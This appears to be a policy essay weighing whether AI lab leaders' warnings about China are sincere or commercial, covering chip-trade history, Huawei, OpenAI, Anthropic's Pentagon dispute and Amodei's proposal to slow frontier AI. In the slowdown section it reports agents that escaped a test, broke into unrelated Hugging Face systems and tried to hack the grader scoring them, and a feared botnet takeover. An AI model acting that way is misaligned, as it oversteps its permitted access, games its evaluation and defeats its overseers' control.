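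Opinions of the whole programme vary. The Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy* argues that neither the market-share target nor Sematech had lasting success, and notes that some of the equipment makers Sematech supported soon went out of business. Hufbauer and Jung, in *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, examined 18 cases and found that support for research had by far the best record, while import protection usually failed to make an industry competitive. The chip industry's experience broadly fits their findings, since Sematech probably did some good at a modest cost, while the price floors cost American buyers far more than American producers gained.

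### Facebook's Chinese competitors

The nearest precedent for today's AI companies is Facebook, which in 2018 used competition from China as a reason for Congress to regulate it lightly. That April, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to Transformer, he described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", though he accepted that companies should ask for special consent before using such sensitive features. Two years earlier, when Facebook still hoped to return to China, he had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

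Zuckerberg used the argument again in October 2019, at a House hearing on Libra, a digital currency that Facebook planned to launch with partners. Regulators feared that it would help money launderers and weaken governments' control over money. He told the committee that China was moving quickly on a similar idea and that Libra would extend America's financial leadership.

He was partly right both times. China began public trials of a digital yuan in 2020, though it has not displaced the dollar. TikTok, a Chinese competitor, did take a great deal of business from Facebook, but it succeeded because it was very good at choosing short videos that people wanted to watch. American privacy rules can't have been the reason, because Congress never passed a general privacy law. Facebook shut down its own facial recognition system in 2021, citing public concern about the technology.

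Zuckerberg's argument about China doesn't seem to have achieved much. The lack of a privacy law suited Facebook, but Congress had failed to pass one for years before he mentioned China. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in July 2019. Regulators never dropped their objections to Libra, and its backers sold what was left of the project in early 2022. Zuckerberg still makes the argument, now in support of open models.

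### Huawei and 5G

Huawei sold 5G network equipment, often more cheaply than its competitors. American officials feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks. Nobody has published proof that it did either with 5G equipment. British inspectors found serious flaws in Huawei's software, which they attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. Hackers can exploit such flaws whatever their origin, and a government can reasonably keep the equipment out of its phone network without proof of espionage.

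Some of Huawei's competitors stood to gain from restrictions on it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2012 that American rivals, including the network equipment maker Cisco, had encouraged official scrutiny of the company. By the time of 5G, the United States had no large maker of mobile base stations, so the companies most likely to benefit from a ban were Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden. But Ericsson's chief executive criticised Sweden's 2020 decision to exclude Huawei, because his company also sold equipment in China and risked retaliation.

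American chip makers were even less enthusiastic about the fight. Bown contrasts their reluctance with the 1980s, when they started that decade's dispute themselves. More than a third of their revenue now came from companies in China. After Washington restricted chip sales to Huawei in 2019, Huawei bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead, so the main effect of the first controls was that American suppliers lost a customer. Washington then threatened to cut those foreign chip makers off from American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei.

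The second attempt worked much better, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. In January 2020 Britain had decided to allow Huawei a limited part in its 5G network. It reversed the decision in July, largely because the sanctions would force Huawei to replace its usual chips with ones that British officials might not be able to vet.

Concern about Huawei persists, so it is too early to say whether the policy will outlast that concern. But the policy has already spread well beyond phone networks. In October 2022 Washington used the same legal method for its controls on AI chips. Huawei, which designed chips before the sanctions, gained a captive market for them at home.

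### True warnings and convenient remedies

| | Was the threat real? | Who gained? | Did the response work? | Did it outlast the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Greatly overstated | The Air Force, and Kennedy as a candidate | There was no gap to close | Yes |
| 1986 chip agreement | Yes, but the industry misjudged the causes | Japanese and Korean producers, Micron, Texas Instruments | It raised sales in Japan but did not revive American memory production | Partly: the price floors ended in 1991, but dumping cases continued against others |
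| Sematech | As above | Its members, especially large ones | Probably, to some extent | The subsidy ended in 1996 |
| Facebook | Yes, but American rules were not the reason | Facebook, if anyone | Congress gave it no clear benefit | Meta still uses the argument |
| Huawei | Plausible, without public proof | Nokia and Ericsson, with mixed feelings | Yes, at the second attempt | The threat remains |

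A company's interest in a warning is therefore poor evidence that the warning is false, but it is a better reason to doubt the remedy the company proposes. The SIA was right that its members were losing to Japan. But if the causes were low investment, defects and a strong dollar, a guaranteed share of the Japanese market would fix none of them, though it would bring the members sales. Such a request may be innocent, since companies know their own difficulties best and naturally ask for whatever would ease them. Somebody else has to consider how the request would affect everyone else.

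An exaggerated threat can also lead to good policy. After Sputnik, the Pentagon created the research agency now called DARPA, which Hufbauer and Jung single out for its outstanding record. The same fear led to exaggerated claims of a missile gap. The accuracy of a warning is therefore a separate question from the quality of the response, and a few famous cases can't show how often accurate warnings and good responses occur together.

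In the chip dispute, organised opposition did more than expert criticism to correct the policy. Government economists had objected to the SIA's demands from the start and lost. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby for computer makers, and the US trade representative told them and the SIA to agree on a joint position. In 1991 the agreement dropped the minimum prices, which had hurt computer makers, but kept the market-share target, which cost them nothing. Nvidia now plays a similar part in the argument over chip controls, but the people whom weaker AI safety rules would harm are much more scattered.

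## Conviction and commercial interest

The American chip makers of the 1980s obviously stood to gain from what they told Washington about Japan, but they were right that they were losing to Japanese competitors. Similarly, an AI executive's motives don't show whether his claims about China are true. Motives matter when outsiders have to take a company's word, for example about what its private records show on distillation, or when they want to predict what the company will do if following its principles would cost it money.

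### How to tell conviction from a sales pitch

A lab leader who sincerely believes that democracies must stay ahead of China should be willing to lose money over it, should say much the same thing to different audiences and governments, and should have started saying it before it was profitable. If the argument is mainly commercial, it should appear whenever the company wants a contract, a subsidy or lighter regulation, and it should hurt whichever rivals trouble the company most.

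Most of what executives say about China is consistent with both conviction and commercial interest, since the same person can hold the belief and profit from it. An action is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere company would be more likely to take it than a purely commercial one. In an invented example, nine in ten companies of either kind would cite China when asking for cheap electricity, so the request is no evidence either way. But if half of the sincere companies would turn away paying customers over China, and only one in ten of the others would, then doing so multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by five. The example shows why expensive acts deserve more attention than speeches.

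CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender would be hurt by backing down. A company can send one by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, spending money up front, committing to later costs, or taking on a cost now that it may recover over time. CSET also notes that AI companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries. Its analysis contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the analysis, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman complained to her about it shortly before the board fired him in November 2023. He returned within days.

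### Altman's Chinese Manhattan Project

Altman was using the argument before his 2024 essay. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that from 2017 he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, he replied "I've heard things" when officials asked for his source. One official who investigated the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

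China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI that July, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real plan. But that plan was public, and his claim of a state project to build AGI was far more alarming. Altman began giving the warning early, but this is only weak evidence of sincerity because the warning came with a request for money from the beginning.

In the same year OpenAI's leaders discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, mused about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI would have raised money by creating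 a security dilemma. It dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit. The episode is weak evidence about its leaders' views today, because the company was young and discarded the idea. Still, people who thought an authoritarian lead would be a disaster would hardly have considered selling AGI to authoritarian governments.

Altman's tone has changed several times since. In 2023 he asked for China's help with safety, in 2024 he saw "no third option" besides a democratic or an authoritarian future, and by 2026 OpenAI favoured a global AI body that included China. OpenAI's needs explain the timing better than the evidence about China does, since one would expect that evidence to make him more alarmed as Chinese labs caught up. The company was short of money in 2017. By 2024 and 2025 it wanted power plants, permits and relief from state laws, and when it backed the global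 body in May 2026, Trump was arriving in Beijing to improve relations. A more charitable explanation is that Altman came to doubt that anyone could keep China far behind, which would be a good reason to start talking to it.

He has also cultivated both parties. Transformer lists him among the people who gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund. The Information describes him as a once reliable Democratic donor who had lost faith in Joe Biden, befriended the Trump White House, and was returning to liberal fundraising with an event for Senator Mark Warner. Many executives hedge this way, and his view of China may still be sincere, but his hedging leaves little reason to think he would risk his access to a government over it.

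OpenAI has given up very little for its argument about China. When it blocked Chinese developers in 2024, it lost customers it had never officially served. Its partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which it presented as a step for democracy, brought it business. Toner, who now runs CSET, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this presentation "certainly looks cynical to me". She has reasons to think badly of Altman, but the UAE is a monarchy, so one can agree with her without sharing them. OpenAI's geopolitical defence of the deal would also support any other sale it might want to make in the Gulf.

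Commercial interest therefore explains better than conviction does when OpenAI talks about China and what it asks for, though Altman may believe everything the company says on the subject.

### What Anthropic gave up in China

Anthropic has a stronger record of costly acts. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says the company gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He doesn't say over what period. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year just before it banned Chinese-controlled customers in September 2025, so the loss was probably around a twentieth of its sales. Anthropic was growing fast enough to replace that within a month or two, but few companies give up a twentieth of their sales just for appearances.

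The ban also helped Anthropic commercially, because Chinese labs were using Claude's answers to train competing models and the ban gave Anthropic another reason to close their accounts. But any American lab gains when Chinese competitors have a harder time, including OpenAI, which kept selling to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Only Anthropic lost those customers, and a company that cared only about profit would have left that loss to another lab.

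The timing also supports the view that Anthropic's position is sincere. Amodei published his plan for an entente in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, when Chinese models took hardly any business from Claude. He has since made the same argument to Biden's officials, who largely agreed with him about chips, and to Trump's advisers, who wanted to sell more of them abroad. He could easily have dropped the subject in 2025. Altman, by contrast, dropped the call for talks with Beijing from his proposals when the administration changed.

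Amodei has also quarrelled in public with Nvidia, whose chips nearly every lab uses. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In June Jensen Huang said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". Anthropic risked less by quarrelling than most labs would have, because it also uses chips that Google and Amazon design, and that November Nvidia still agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two months later, Amodei compared Nvidia's planned sales to China with arming North Korea. It is unusual to say this about a major investor's business, which suggests that he believes it.

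Chip controls serve Anthropic's interests. They weaken the labs that sell cheap alternatives to Claude, and they leave more of a scarce product for American buyers. (Nvidia's position is even easier to explain, since it earns money on every chip it can export.) The measures against distillation that Amodei wants would help Anthropic more directly. Shultz (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that distillation as Amodei describes it is a commercial concern and not a national security threat. But it can be both. A Chinese model that learns to write better code from Claude takes Anthropic's customers, and it may also become better at breaking into computers. Amodei's support for these measures therefore doesn't show which concern matters more to him.

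### Gulf money

In July 2025 *WIRED* obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that without this money, staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* points out that he had turned down Saudi money the year before because of national security.

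Anthropic banned customers under Chinese control in the same week that it announced a funding round that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The ban would stop a Singapore software company owned by a Shenzhen firm from buying Claude, but Qatar, a monarchy without free national elections, could own part of Anthropic.

Amodei's defenders can point out that an investor gets a share of the profits, while a customer gets the technology itself. Qatar also isn't going to overtake the United States in AI. If his aim is to stop China from gaining military dominance, he can take Qatari money without contradicting himself. Taking the money is harder to reconcile with his wider claim that democracies should set the terms for AI to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries, because that claim covers all such countries, including Qatar.

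Because the message was internal, it is also some of the best evidence that Amodei's dislike of autocracies is real. He told employees he was "not thrilled" about the decision and called it a "real downside", which would be odd if his position were only a performance for Washington. Employees are an audience too, though, and many of them joined for the company's principles. Amodei gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to keep Claude from Chinese companies, but the memo shows that he abandoned a principle when it threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier.

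He would answer that the two can't be separated, because Anthropic can only influence how AI develops if it stays at the frontier. That may be correct, but the same argument could justify almost any compromise that brings in enough money.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

If Anthropic talked about China mainly to win government contracts, it should have been an easy partner for the Pentagon, and for a while it was. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and the armed forces used it for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a court opinion that describes them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

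In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th, in the same statement in which he mentioned the lost Chinese revenue. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He supported foreign intelligence work and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defence, but considered today's models too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he objected on principle because he thinks the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with the personal data that agencies are already allowed to buy.

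The Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company and said that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

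Anthropic's losses are hard to estimate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) put the value of its Pentagon contract at $200 million. In court, the company said that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, but in March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had assured customers that the vast majority were unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both could be true if customers stayed away because of the publicity or Hegseth's wider order, even though the formal label applied only to work on Pentagon contracts.

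The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked Trump's wider ban. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026),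 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The dispute is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic talks about democracy to win contracts. According to Amodei, the two prohibitions had not hindered the armed forces' use of Claude, so he could have dropped them quietly and kept the work. The refusal did bring Anthropic some goodwill among people it might hire. Fortune (2026) mentions that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting its position. But nobody could have known in February that this goodwill would be worth the president's hostility, and the government might have done much worse.

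However, Amodei's costly refusal is evidence only of his beliefs about surveillance and weapons. If anything, it suggests that he doesn't put beating China above everything else. Someone who did would have let the government use Claude for any lawful purpose and worried about Americans' privacy later. This makes him less of a techno-nationalist than his essays on China can suggest. He is loyal to an idea of what a democratic state should be, and he will refuse an elected government that he thinks has departed from it.

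One democratic objection to this is that voters chose Trump, Congress writes the surveillance laws, and nobody elected Amodei to add two clauses of his own. Altman seems to have meant something similar when he said that week that it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms, a remark Fortune took as aimed at Anthropic. But a supplier in a free country can normally refuse terms it dislikes, and the government can buy from someone else, which Amodei offered to help it do. The objection will be stronger if a few companies come to control something as important as Amodei expects AI to be, because their contract terms will then start to work like laws. People who distrust both the Pentagon and the labs have reason to want Congress to settle the matter.

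Shultz thinks the refusal was less brave than it looked. He writes that Anthropic still enthusiastically backed the American military and helped it in the war with Iran, and that Amodei said in June that he had no idea whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. The two prohibitions did not rule out helping with the war or with such a strike. They show that Anthropic would make sacrifices to keep certain limits, but those limits still allow a great deal of military use.

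### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a long essay arguing that AGI was close, that the Chinese Communist Party would soon recognise this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power supply. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund with the same name as the essay, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The publication Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

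Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when AI shares fell and its banks demanded more collateral for the money it had borrowed. It had to sell many of its shares to Citadel, a larger fund, but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The 65% loss and the 88.5% gain imply that it had more than quintupled in value by the end of June (1.885 divided by 0.35 is about 5.4). Its largest private holding was Anthropic.

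The essay advertised the fund well, but if his account is even roughly right, he was worried about China before he had a fund to promote. He had also raised the subject when it could only hurt him. He says that OpenAI reprimanded him over a memo to its board that warned of Chinese espionage, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in April 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

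An investor in power plants and chips makes money if companies spend enormous sums on AI, whether to defeat China or to sell chatbots. Aschenbrenner's fund therefore shows that he believes in rapid progress, but it doesn't show much about whether he thinks the free world is in danger. It gives him a reason to welcome any policy that speeds up construction, even one he might otherwise think reckless. Managers of such funds also earn fees on other people's money, so his own losses would be smaller than the fund's.

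### The critics and the IPO

Anthropic's motives came under more scrutiny in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI progress as his company prepared to go public. The same day, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate enormous power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). That overstates Amodei's position, since he had explicitly rejected a blanket ban on open models in July. Palihapitiya isn't a neutral observer, because he co-hosts a podcast with David Sacks, whose chip policy Amodei has spent two years attacking.

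The *Global Times* borrowed a good deal from Americans when it attacked Amodei's motives. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that it drew on Palihapitiya and on an article in *The Atlantic* that portrayed Amodei's warnings as a way to dominate the market through fear. Chinese state media are themselves defending companies that Amodei wants to cut off from chips, so they are at least as open to suspicion of self-interest, though they could still be right about Anthropic's incentives.

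Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a better case because his argument doesn't depend on Amodei lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, which is more than he will grant Altman or Musk. But he thinks the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was reportedly telling investors that it might compete for $30 trillion of revenue. Karpf asks why Amodei didn't delay going public if he was so worried. He also notes that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He would prefer stronger enforcement by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

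Anthropic went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. A sincere person could have made the same choice because, as Amodei argued in the Gulf memo, a lab needs a great deal of capital to stay at the frontier. But the choice also fits Karpf's ranking. Anthropic has made sacrifices for its beliefs several times, and none of them threatened its position as a leading lab, at least as far as it could foresee.

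In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scared people into passing rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense to damage them, and that the California law it had supported exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it doesn't cover Chinese labs, which Anthropic openly wants to hold back.

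Anthropic will find it harder to act on its convictions the next time they conflict with its commercial interest. Until November, the loss from turning away a customer or a contract fell on its founders, employees and private backers, many of whom had chosen the company for its principles. It now has public shareholders, who bought in at $83 a share. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit, so it could still turn away business. But it would have to justify the loss to shareholders who never agreed to support an entente of democracies.

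## Slowing down without losing the lead

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he proposed that the whole industry slow down, and he was still asking for this when investors bought Anthropic's shares in November. He kept the China argument but now used it to limit how cautious democracies could safely be.

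### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI has progressed much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every lab to act as if the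 Hugging Face attack had been its own.

He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

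Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Anthropic had already called in June for labs to slow or suspend development, and that Amodei signed the employees' petition in July. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei's rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development and promised to give independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman's short post doesn't mention China, so it doesn't show whether he accepted Amodei's limit on pacing.

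### Three steps and a limit

Under Amodei's plan, labs would take enough time to align and safeguard each new model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

In the first of his three steps, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The other steps depend on it, because a lab has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors have.

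In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he suggested two methods. One would cap the compute that labs use for capabilities research, and the other would block any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

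In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's rule that democracies acting on their own can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both consider gravely dangerous. Amodei thinks Chinese labs would take the alignment risks that American ones were trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

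Under this rule, American labs may slow down only by as much as their lead over China, even when the dangers of AI would make a longer delay useful. If they needed two years to make a model safe and were three months ahead, they could take only three months, unless China agreed to wait too.

### How much time a lead can buy

As a simplified illustration, not a forecast, suppose that American labs are *L* months ahead and that both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American labs slow to a fraction *r* of their normal pace, they lose 1 − *r* months of their lead every month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A 12-month lead lasts 24 months at half pace, 16 months at a quarter of the normal pace, and 12 months with a complete stop. In all three cases, American labs are 12 months behind their normal schedule when the lead runs out, so spreading out the slowdown doesn't increase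 the total delay they can take on before losing the lead.

*America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, points out a tension between the popular claims that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down and that Chinese labs progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, even without a treaty, which could give the United States more room to slow down without losing its lead.

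Suppose a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on copying American work. When American labs slow to a fraction *r* of their normal pace, that share slows with them while the rest continues at full speed, so Chinese progress runs at (1 − *d*) + *dr* of its normal pace. The gap then closes by (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) months each month, and the lead lasts *L*/[(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)] months. With *d* at one half and American labs at half pace, the 12-month lead lasts 48 months instead of 24. If all Chinese progress depended on copying, the lead would never run out.

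| Lead at the start | Share of Chinese progress copied | How long the lead lasts at half pace | Total American delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | One half | 48 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | None | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | One half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | Three quarters | 24 months | 12 months |

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but American models are only three or four months ahead as of late 2026. On these assumptions, a three-month lead allows a one-year delay only if at least three quarters of Chinese progress comes from copying, and a two-year delay only if at least seven eighths does. Nobody has shown that the share is anywhere near that high. *America First* says that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use.

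The calculation also explains why Amodei asks for a slowdown and for tougher measures against China in the same essay. He needs the measures so that American labs can slow down without losing their lead. If China got half its progress from copying, and the United States stopped all of it, Chinese labs would drop to half speed unless they found a substitute. American labs could then also go at half speed for as long as they liked and stay just as far ahead.

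### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the size of the lead, *L*. This year's estimates for general ability range from 3 to 8 months, so at half pace the lead could last from 6 to 16 months. A government that planned for 16 months but had overestimated the lead would fall behind before it expected to speed up again.

Those estimates also leave out unreleased models, which labs in either country may have. *America First* raises the possibility that American labs would release models more slowly but keep developing them privately at nearly full speed. That would preserve the lead by leaving Chinese labs less to copy. It would do much less for safety, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

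Theft could erase the American lead overnight. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, copy secret methods or distill the models. Parrack doubts that the labs are on course to protect themselves against a determined state. But labs face this problem whether they race or slow down, and a slower pace would leave more time to improve security.

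Parrack also thinks months are the wrong measure of the lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, it could slow to a little over half speed and still match the Chinese lab's pace, keeping its whole lead. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them. Haste can also slow a lab down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier lab might have lost less time.

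This is the best argument that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, but there is little sign of the speed advantage so far. If American labs did research nearly twice as fast, the gap should have been widening, and it hasn't. Copying may have offset the advantage, or the advantage may appear only as AI takes over more of the research, as Parrack expects.

The calculation also assumes steady progress, but Amodei wants to slow down because progress is speeding up. A country that slowed down just as its rival's research began to accelerate could lose more than the formula implies.

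### Objections from both sides

Trump and other American critics think any slowdown helps China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win at AI either by owning the open model that everybody else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections, tests before release and the power to withdraw a faulty model suit closed models better than open ones, which nobody can recall. He cites a report that people downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months.

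Leavy has a point about open weights, because a rule that developers must be able to recall a dangerous model would effectively ban publishing the most powerful ones. His objection about superintelligence is weaker, since Amodei's limit exists to stop China from reaching it first. Still, a country that slows down by its full lead ends up level with its rival, which is the "neck and neck" outcome that Anthropic's 2028 paper warned against. Amodei would presumably want American labs to speed up again well before then, so they could use only part of their lead to slow down.

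Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines a lead. Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, factories and the number of people who use AI. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers, however good the model that steers them. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is a specific difference in what each side can do, such as the ability to hack the other's weapons systems in a way it can't detect or repair.

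The choice of measure matters because, under Amodei's rule, the permitted delay depends on the length of the lead. The American lead on cyber tasks appears to be about twice as long as the lead in general ability, so the permitted delay would roughly double if a government counted the cyber lead instead.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. That seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both a Chinese project that runs into alignment problems and one that avoids them. Bauschard's worry about how China would react is harder to answer. A large American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and he cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work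 if it thought they were close to AGI.

Critics on the other side think Amodei asks for too little. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will restrain anyone. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for one of their jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books. If he is right, the other two steps are weaker too, since neither American competitors nor Beijing would have much reason to trust the evaluators' reports.

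### The November essay

On 30 November, Amodei answered part of this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh explains that labs would have to assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. He thinks this comes close to a licence to train. Anthropic has already adopted a version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones.

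Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, the other method he suggested in September, because thresholds reward labs for making their models safer. Thresholds also threaten Nvidia's sales less directly. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed the rules.

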